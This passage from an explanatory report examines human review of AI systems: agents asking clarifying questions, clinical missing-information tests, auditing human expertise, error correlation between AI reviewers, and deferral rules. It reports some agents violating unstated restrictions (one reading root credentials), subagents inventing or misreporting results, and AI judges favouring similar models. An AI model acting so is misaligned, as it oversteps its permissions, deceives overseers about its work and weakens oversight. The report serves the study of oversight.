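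Keeping every labeller's answer would let the filter learn which messages readers disagree about, which is useful if doubtful messages can go to a person. But whether a given message is abusive depends on who sent it, and neither the text nor the labels contain that information, so the share of labellers who call a message abusive is not the probability that it is.

### Medical questions with information removed

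Doctors often work from incomplete histories, and several researchers have tested whether language models can detect missing information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions and GPT-5 for only 19%. However, GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers with more than 80% confidence, doing so on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

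This tests missing information less directly than it sounds, because the researchers removed only the correct answer and kept the facts about each patient. A model that picked the nearest remaining option was wrong, but the "insufficient information" option wasn't quite true either. The researchers also added warnings to intact questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and GPT-5's accuracy and confidence barely changed. It is hard to fault the model for this, since no details were missing.

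*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on 300 questions from a US medical licensing exam with the case description deleted. One of the options was that there was not enough information. Grok 4.3 still chose a medical answer 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 22% of the time.

Afrasyab also repeated the deleted-answer test on 200 of the Indian exam questions. The four models picked a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, while every model that Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested failed to choose the safe option at least 61% of the time. Newer models probably explain some of the difference. But Afrasyab also used a replacement option that was true, that none of the other answers was correct, and mentioned in the prompt that such an option might appear.

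Models did worse in conversation, where real patients don't offer a list of options. Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and collected the models' replies. Two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written each one. One judged 48% of the replies too confident given what was missing, and the other judged 30% too confident. Some of the cuts had removed nothing important. Among the 28 replies to messages that Afrasyab judged had lost clinical information, the figures were 54% and 32%.

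A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose doctors order a scan when a patient's risk score reaches 3 points, and one item worth a single point is missing. A patient who already has 3 points needs the scan regardless of the missing item. If the patient has 2 points, the decision depends on that item, so someone has to find out. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a missing item matters, using scoring systems they have already explained correctly. In 102 of the 125 errors it classifies, the model filled in a plausible value for the missing item and drew a firm conclusion from it. In another 18, the model treated the missing item as decisive and either declined to answer or chose a more severe conclusion as a precaution.

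Missing information is easy to mistake for a negative answer. If a patient's notes don't mention that a headache came on suddenly, perhaps it didn't, or perhaps nobody asked. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which leading models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser.

### Whether agents ask

An agent can often ask the user to clarify a request. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents do this, using 500 reports of real software faults. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, and a second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using the full report. Without explicit encouragement, the agents almost never asked questions.

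In one experiment, the agents received either the full report or the summary and were told they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of them. When the agents were told that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about only 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction. DeepSeek-V2 failed to ask about 31% of the summaries with the mildest wording but 94% with the strongest. Under the strongest wording, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports.

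When the researchers required the models to ask questions, all six fixed significantly more of the faults described in the summaries, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Most of these agents could therefore use the answers they received, although few could tell when they needed to ask.

These models are now old, but newer ones also gain a great deal from asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with the client's incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then must write the software without further help. It succeeds at a task only if the software passes every test.

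| Share of tasks passed | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the harm of not asking questions. The tests require particular commands and file formats, so an agent that guessed different ones would fail even if its program did what the client wanted. The instructions also told the agents to clarify these details, so the experiment measures how well they use a conversation but not whether they would start one. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

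### Gaps that don't stop the work

Agents ask far more often about some gaps than others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions ambiguous or missing. They ran five recent models in four harnesses, for more than 20,000 runs in all. Agents could ask for clarification but got no reply, so the last column of the table estimates how they would have done with answers. For each run in which the agent asked a question, the estimate uses the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions.

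| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Task completed | Completed within the restrictions | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
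| Restrictions missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent has some reason to ask when its goal is missing, because it can't make much progress without one. When only a restriction is missing, it can still finish the job. In the last row, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but they broke the missing restrictions every time they finished. In one task, an agent had to create a storage area in a cloud account. It succeeded in all three runs with complete instructions and all three with the restrictions missing, but it read a file of root credentials, which give full control of an account, only when the restrictions were missing.

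Nobody had told the agents about the rule, and a new employee might have opened the file too. Such rules can go unstated because an experienced engineer would not need them in writing, and the person giving the instruction may not remember that they need saying. Huang and colleagues deliberately put restricted tools within reach, so the violation rate is weak evidence about ordinary offices.

Language models also seem worse at noticing what is absent than what is present. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find what someone had cut from a document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in this test, models given both the original and the edited version scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average for omissions. The score combines how many changes a model finds with how many of its findings are correct.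 The suggested explanation is that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, has nothing to relate to where a passage was deleted. Placeholders at the cuts improved the results substantially, which supports this explanation. It also suggests that a request form with an empty box for restrictions might prompt more questions than a free-text message. An unstated norm is probably harder to detect than a cut, because there is no fuller version of the instruction to compare it with.

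### What questions cost

Asking about everything would close most of these gaps but waste the user's time. As with review, a question is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose a wrong date wastes 20 minutes of the clinic's time and a question takes 1 minute. With 70/30 odds, guessing loses 6 minutes on average, so the system should ask. If 98% of patients wrote the day first, guessing would lose only 24 seconds on average, and the system should not ask.

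The rule depends on a good estimate of how likely the guess is to be wrong, and a system that is overconfident on hard cases will ask too rarely. It also depends on how many requests are incomplete. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, each agent was equally likely to get a summary or a full report. The next table applies their rates to 1,000 requests, of which only 100 are incomplete. It assumes that a missed gap wastes one hour and, optimistically, that every question about an incomplete request fills the gap.

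| Agent and instruction | Needed questions | Needless questions | Gaps missed | Hours lost at 2 minutes per question | Hours lost at 10 minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strongest wording | 82 | 27 | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, middle wording | 91 | 216 | 9 | 19 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongest wording | 94 | 837 | 6 | 37 | 161 |

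If asking a question has little downside, even Llama's indiscriminate asking is far better than never asking, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 comes out slightly ahead although 70% of its questions are needless. If the downside is large, Claude Sonnet 4 is clearly best and Llama is worse than an agent that never asks. The downside of each question may also grow as the agent asks more of them, because people who keep getting pointless questions are likely to answer carelessly.

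Agents can reduce the burden on users by exploring the code before asking questions. The two Claude Sonnet models did this, and asked only for information they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4 questions per report and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6, for about the same gain in information. DeepSeek-V2 asked at once, often about technical details that the user would not know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) discourages vague questions by having its simulated person supply a missing fact only when a question directly targets it.

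How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software around the model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47% of runs with unclear instructions when it used the NullClaw harness, and in 3% when it used OpenClaw. An organisation whose agent asks too rarely or too often may therefore be able to change the harness before replacing the model.

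### Who can settle the meaning

The person who wrote an instruction is the best person to ask what it means, because they know what they meant. The patient can say whether 03/04 is in March or April, and no further evidence is needed. But the writer may not have decided yet, or may not understand the question. The simulated clients in the Upwork tasks had a complete and fixed list of requirements, which real clients rarely have.

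Models can also misunderstand a clear answer. Li and colleagues questioned models before any coding began and found that they incorrectly described between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements the simulated client had fully explained. So it is worth having the author check the agent's understanding as well as answer its questions.

Reviewing only the finished work may catch a mistake too late or miss it entirely. In one *AM-Bench* task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report from website logs in twelve runs, some with complete instructions and some with ambiguous restrictions. All twelve reports were identical, so someone who read only the reports would have approved them all, even though the agent had broken the restrictions in five of the runs.

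A third-party reviewer has to infer what the author meant, and competent reviewers can disagree. The two clinicians in the study by Afrasyab gave the same verdict on 37 of the 50 replies, or 74%. If every reply had one correct verdict, at least one clinician would be wrong on each of the other 13, and their average error rate would be at least 13%. But their overall totals imply that the same clinician was more lenient in 11 of those 13 cases. This looks more like a difference in how much doubt each thought a reply should express than like carelessness, and more careful reading would not resolve that difference.

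Afrasyab, also a physician, rated the replies as a third judge and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of them. A majority vote among the three therefore accepts 54% of the replies, close to the stricter clinician's 52% and well below the lenient clinician's 70%. A system trained on the majority verdicts would learn only the stricter standard.

A stranger who insults a choir can claim to have been joking, and a moderator has good reason to doubt the claim. Earlier messages between the sender and the choir, or the fact that the sender sings in it, would be better evidence. The moderator also has to consider how the message affects its recipients, whatever the sender intended. A moderator who sees only the message has to guess from the same words as an automated filter.

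## What a human reviewer knows that the system does not

A receptionist who can phone the patient has an advantage over a reviewer who sees only the message. That advantage has an exact definition, and anyone with good records of past decisions can test for it.

### The condition

Let *X* be the inputs the system receives, *Y* the outcome it tries to predict and *H* a person's judgement of the same case. The person can improve on every possible algorithm that uses *X* only if *H* still tells us something about *Y* when we already know *X*. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, express the opposite case as a statement of independence:

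*Y* ⊥ *H* | *X*

Among cases with identical inputs, those the person judged risky turn out badly no more often than those the person judged safe.

*H* can add something only if it depends on facts outside *X* that also affect *Y*. This unobserved information is available to the reviewer but not to the system. For example, a doctor can ask a patient about blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous, even if the medical record doesn't mention them. Someone who works only from *X* produces a judgement that is some function of *X* plus random variation, and a good enough algorithm could compute the same function without the variation.

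The condition concerns the best algorithm that anyone could build from *X*, and real systems can be much worse, particularly on unfamiliar cases. A radiologist who ignores the mark left by a portable X-ray machine will outperform a system that relies on it, even though both have the same image. Retraining the system well would remove that advantage, but an advantage based on information the system doesn't observe lasts until someone provides that information.

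### Swapping the judgements

Alur and colleagues test whether a person has information the system lacks. They pair cases that look alike in the system's data, swap the person's predictions within randomly chosen pairs, and check whether the predictions become less accurate.

Suppose two bleeding patients, Ann and Ben, have identical records. The doctor admits Ann and sends Ben home, and later Ann turns out to have needed the hospital while Ben didn't. The doctor made no errors, but swapping the decisions would have produced two. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, she would have been just as likely to admit Ben and send Ann home. Pairs in which both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome don't count, because swapping their decisions wouldn't change the number of errors.

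Suppose eight pairs count and the doctor got seven of them the right way round. Coin flips would match or beat that result only 9 times in 256, or 3.5%, so she probably knew something the records didn't contain.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula with nine inputs, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, which meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

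| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Formula: admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Formula: admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The formula was more accurate than the physicians at either cut-off, although using the higher one would have meant sending home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. Yet the physicians easily passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. No algorithm using only those nine inputs could have distinguished between the patients in each pair.

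The other 956 pairs didn't count, in many cases presumably because the physicians had admitted both patients. The result is therefore strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but little evidence of how useful it was. It also applies only to these nine inputs, and a system that could read the doctor's notes might have some of the same information.

### Why a less accurate person can pass

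An invented example shows how a doctor can be less accurate than an algorithm and still improve on it. Two groups have 100 patients each, and everyone within a group has the same *X*. In group A, 50 patients need to be in hospital, compared with 5 in group B. The algorithm sends everyone home.

| Right decisions | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 50 | 95 | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |
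| Doctor | 70 | 60 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Doctor decides A, algorithm decides B | 70 | 95 | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |

No algorithm limited to *X* can make more than 145 right decisions, because it has to treat everyone in a group alike. The doctor makes only 130, because she admits far too many people from group B. But she can partly tell the patients in group A apart, so letting her decide those cases and the algorithm decide group B gets more decisions right than either would alone.

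Her judgement is also somewhat informative in group B. Suppose she admits 4 of the 5 patients who need admission and 39 of the 95 who don't. About 9% of the patients she admits need admission, compared with about 2% of those she sends home. Since 9% is far below half, sending everyone home remains the most accurate policy. Following her advice in group B makes sense only if missing an ill patient is at least ten times as harmful as a needless admission.

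Passing the test is therefore necessary for improving on every algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee that a given review process will raise accuracy. The test can also mislead if the person's decision affects the outcome. If admission made urgent treatment more likely, physicians would seem to have predicted outcomes they had partly caused. In these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

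### Patients that algorithms can't tell apart

Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs. Even with nine simple inputs, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups of people with identical records, most with only a handful of people. These groups are enough to show that physicians add information on average, but not to identify which patients they add it for.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore use larger groups. They choose a class of algorithms that someone might realistically use and look for groups of patients within which none of those algorithms can usefully separate high risk from low. Formally, a group is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm *f* in the class,

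|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α within the group

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within each group, a simple regression then predicts *Y* from the person's judgement *H*. If *Y* and *H* both lie between 0 and 1, the paper proves that within each group

squared error using *H* ≤ squared error of any *f* in the class + 2α − 4 · Cov(*Y*, *H*)²

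The last term is the guaranteed gain from the person's judgement. In group A above, half of the patients need the hospital, the doctor admits half, and 35% both need it and are admitted. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the guaranteed gain is 0.04. Without the doctor's decision, the best prediction for everyone in the group is 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. With it, the best prediction is 70% for the patients she admits and 30% for the others, and the error falls to 0.21.

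For the bleeding patients, the researchers chose decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions per patient, which produced seven groups. In data held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups. But averaged over all patients, adding the physicians' judgement reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

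The physicians' judgement was valuable mostly in one of the groups. Alur and colleagues describe a policy that consults a physician only about that group and automates the other 86% of decisions. It would needlessly admit 53.6% of the patients without an adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. It would admit 97.4% of the patients who did have one, compared with 99.7% for the physicians. Clinical guidelines call for at least 99%, so a hospital probably couldn't adopt it. The researchers compared all 2,187 possible policies of this type on the same 724 patients, which makes any policy that looks good seem somewhat better than it is.

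### The Allegheny County hotline

The emergency-room formula worked as designed, but a risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received wrong inputs for months. The people who used the tool could learn about each case in other ways.

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in". They hear what the caller says and can look up the family's records, which contain hundreds of items on earlier welfare cases, criminal history and other matters. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense the records into a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another the chance of a further report. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled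 the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

Some of the database queries that fed the tool wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed, usually only slightly, from the one that correct inputs would have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined how workers had responded to the errors. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and exclude those the county must investigate by law.

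The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score made them mandatory screen-ins, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

The reviewers' decisions, though, matched the corrected scores better than the displayed scores. They screened in around 30% of cases with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the cases whose corrected scores were that low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and around 30% of the others. Cases that should have been mandatory had about the same chance of investigation whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

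Later decisions suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. In the same 11-to-15 band, social workers decided after an investigation to offer services to the family in more than half of the cases whose score had been too low, and in 15% of the others.

The workers corrected overestimates less well. They screened in 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they resisted the label more often when it was wrong but still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. Below the highest band of scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. They may have been cautious, since missing a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. It may also be easier to notice an alarming fact in the records than to conclude from the absence of such facts that a high score is wrong.

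Because the study is retrospective, it shows what trained people did with real reports when scores were wrong. Deliberately showing them false scores would have been unethical. But the study can't separate the effect of the call from that of the records, or show what would have happened without the supervisor rule. It also measures errors against the tool's own corrected score rather than the child's actual risk. The workers may simply have had the information the tool would have used if its inputs had been working. That information was still very useful while the inputs were wrong, but the study doesn't show that the workers could improve on a tool that worked properly.

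De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that people hired later may not read the raw records as well. The tool also showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. If workers had seen a row of zeros for a family with a long history, they might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

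### Having information and using it

Reviewers don't always know which facts the system lacks. Hotline workers have told interviewers that they were unsure what the tool took into account, according to *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023). A reviewer who doesn't know may count the same fact twice, or assume the score already includes something it doesn't.

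Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what information an AI model lacks. In their study, 664 people predicted house prices with help from a model that lacked some features of each house that participants could see. Those who received reminders about these features were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but their predictions were no more accurate. People with little experience of house prices did worse if they learned about the missing features during training but received no reminders during the task.

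In all conditions, people using the model were more accurate than the model alone. So the extra facts helped, but pointing them out didn't help people use them better. A reviewer still has to judge how much a fact missing from the model should change its prediction, which takes experience of similar cases.

### What two research teams saw

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts review AI agents' work on problems that the experts knew well and the agents had only just begun to study. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect distribution shift in models that work on tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional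 computing power to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the persona paper, the authors objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and had not justified its small training set. In the other paper, the agent tried six ways of detecting a shift, abandoned them all within fourteen hours and then argued that no method of that kind would work. Six failed attempts do not show that, and Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the argument "a huge leap".

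The agents' own AI reviewers had noticed much of this. One wrote that failures of six hand-designed statistics did not establish the paper's conclusion, nearly the same objection as Nguyen's. But the AI reviews mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data or a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. The authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could tell which flaws made the papers worthless.

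The evidence is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Since their verdict was the measure of success, the study can't show whether other experts would have agreed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the distribution-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

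### When formulas beat experts

Research has long cast doubt on expert judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas, even very simple ones, were often more accurate, and Alur and colleagues note that later research has largely supported his findings.

People are less consistent than a formula, which gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. Alur and colleagues cite research which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, an error that a formula that ignored football would have avoided.

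This is a strong objection to review by someone who has only the information a well-trained system has, but it is weaker when the reviewer knows other facts. The physicians in the emergency-room study were less accurate than a simple formula, as Meehl would have expected, yet they still knew things the formula left out.

However, people can waste an information advantage. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from seeing someone's judgements. They applied this measure to a study in which 5,524 people tried to identify deepfake videos. The AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people could see the AI system's predictions, their final decisions contained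 only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

A compromise is to let people supply information and use a formula to set how much weight it gets. The regression in the indistinguishability framework does this, giving weight to a physician's judgement only if it predicts outcomes within a group. A hospital could also add a box for blood thinners to its form and include the answer in the score. This works for facts that people can anticipate and write down, but less well for an odd remark in a hotline call, which nobody would have thought to put on a form.

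### A second model as the reviewer

If the reviewer's job is to find errors, another AI model might do it faster and more cheaply than a person. Whether it would help depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, and each checker misses a share *m*, the formula becomes:

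share that both miss = *m*² + ρ · *m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, more than six times as many errors get through as would if the checkers were independent. An organisation that tested each checker separately would not notice, because each would still catch 90% of errors.

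Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' answers are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

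Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give to each.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' answers to exam-style questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

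Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, so their figures may not apply to current ones. But if the trend has continued, a second model is a less independent check today than it was then.

When the necessary information is missing, a second model may not help at all. In the clinic example, every good model given only the message will read "03/04" as April 3, so all of them will be wrong about the same patients. The correlation between their errors is 1, so a hundred models would catch no more of these errors than one.

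AI reviewers do better when they can check the evidence themselves. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the problem every time. In these cases, the reviewer needs access to the facts but does not need to be human. A model that could message the patient and read the reply could confirm the date as well as a receptionist.

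There is less evidence on whether people are less likely than a second AI model to be wrong on the same cases as the first. Averages from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed allow a rough estimate of how often human and AI errors coincide. People working alone and the AI system were both wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with about 7% if their errors had been independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.15, although the figures are rounded and pool very different tasks.

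In the analysis by Guo and colleagues, radiologists' reports on chest X-rays added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested, and each model added information to the reports. In the deepfake study, people seemed more likely than the AI system to miss the significance of a flickering face, while the AI system made less use of whether someone in the video had dark skin. Neither analysis compared a person with a second AI model as a checker of the first, which is the comparison an organisation would need.

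If the estimate of 0.15 is roughly right, a person can be a better second reviewer than another model even if the person misses more errors. Suppose the first model misses 10% of errors and a person misses 30%. At a correlation of 0.15, about 5% of errors get past both, compared with 6.4% for two models that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.6. The person stops being the better choice once the correlation passes about 0.25. That could easily happen in practice. The people in the ten datasets answered before they saw the AI system's advice, but reviewers who see its answer first may repeat its mistakes through automation bias, which would make their errors overlap much more with the system's.

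## How uncertain or unfamiliar cases are sent to a person

A reviewer can correct an error only if the case reaches them. Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of letting the system decide it. The rules for choosing which cases to defer differ mainly in what an organisation needs to know to apply them.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule sends a case to a person when the system's confidence falls below a set level. Chow's rule sets that level by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of passing the case on. It is named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters.

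Let *p* be the system's confidence in its answer, *h* the accuracy of the person who would decide instead, *C* the harm from a wrong answer and *k* the burden of one review. If the system decides, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)·*C*. If the person decides, it is (1 − *h*)·*C* + *k*. Deferral is therefore better when

*p* < *h* − *k*/*C*

(Chow's own version uses a single fixed cost for each case the machine declines to decide.) Suppose a wrong decision costs an insurer $200, a review costs $10, and its staff are right 92% of the time. The threshold is then 0.92 − 10/200, or 87%.

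If the system is perfectly calibrated and the person is equally accurate on every case, no rule does better than sending the person every case below a set confidence cutoff. Unfamiliar cases can make both assumptions false. If a system reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, and the cutoff is below 95%, it won't send any of them to a person.

### Learned deferral

Learned deferral drops the assumption that the person is equally accurate on every case. It estimates, for each input *x*, whether the person or the system is more likely to be right, and defers if

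*P*(person right | *x*) > *P*(system right | *x*)

Suppose the insurer's system is 70% confident about each of two claims. One has a smudged form, which staff read correctly 95% of the time. The other may have a forged signature, which staff judge correctly only 55% of the time. A threshold of 87% sends both claims to staff, but learned deferral sends only the one with the smudged form.

To learn this, the algorithm needs past cases with known outcomes and records of people's decisions on them. Such records are scarce, so researchers often simulate the people. *FiFAR* (2023), a benchmark for fraud detection, includes predictions from 50 synthetic analysts. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves et al. (2024) limited each synthetic analyst's workload, and their method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods.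 Real analysts may be less predictable than simulated ones.

The deferral rule can also be uncertain. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the rule output "defer", "keep" or both, where "both" means that it is unclear which is better. They report that this information led to safer decisions on tasks such as classifying images and detecting hate speech. A cautious organisation could defer every case marked "both".

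### Distance from the training data

A distance score measures how unusual an input is, whatever the system's confidence. For a single measurement, the score can be the number of standard deviations from the training average. Combinations matter too. If *u* and *v* are two measurements in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them, a common score is

distance² = (*u*² − 2ρ·*u*·*v* + *v*²) / (1 − ρ²)

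Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. A patient who is equally tall but 1.5 standard deviations below average in weight has a distance of 4.7. Neither of the second patient's measurements is unusual alone, but the combination is rare.

This method needs only the training inputs, not a record of human decisions. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that sends any case beyond a set boundary to a person. Developers can adjust the boundary, because the model may still be more accurate than the person on cases that are only slightly unusual. This flexibility matters because one model in the heart-sound results did far better on the more distant recordings than on familiar ones.

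Distance scores can't detect ambiguity in ordinary inputs. The message "Can I move my appointment to 03/04?" could mean March 4 or April 3, but it is close to thousands of others in the clinic's records.

### Rules that people write

In conditional delegation, people decide in advance where they trust the model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this on content moderation. For example, a moderator might search for comments containing the word "trash" and find that the model can distinguish insults from remarks about recycling. The moderator then adds "trash" to a list, and the model may act only on comments that contain a listed word and that it classifies as toxic.

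The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers to write such lists. Some worked with a model trained on comments from the same community, and others with a model trained on different data. The main measure was precision, the share of comments the system acted on that were toxic. With both models, the lists raised precision above that of the model alone.

Many moderators already use a list of banned words with no model. Conditional delegation outperformed these lists when the model had trained on the same community's comments, but not when it had trained on different data. So people could find regions where the weaker model did better than usual, but it still wasn't good enough there to be worth using over a word list.

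The model developed by Lai and colleagues needed local limits. When they tried a version of it on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. The experiment took no action on comments outside the trusted regions, since volunteer moderators can't read everything. In a hospital or a bank, such cases would have to go to a person.

### Errors that stay with the system

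All these methods fail to send some errors to a person. A threshold misses errors that the system makes with high confidence, a distance score misses errors on ordinary-looking inputs, and conditional delegation misses errors inside a trusted region.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, 40 of them with high confidence. Under the threshold, 200 cases are sent to a reviewer, including the other 60 errors and 140 right answers. The table compares a perfect reviewer with the hypothetical one from earlier, who corrects half of the wrong answers and changes 3% of the right ones to wrong ones.

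| Per 1,000 cases (illustrative) | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 200 deferred cases, invented reviewer | 30 | 4.2 | 92.58% |
| 200 deferred cases, perfect reviewer | 60 | 0 | 96% |
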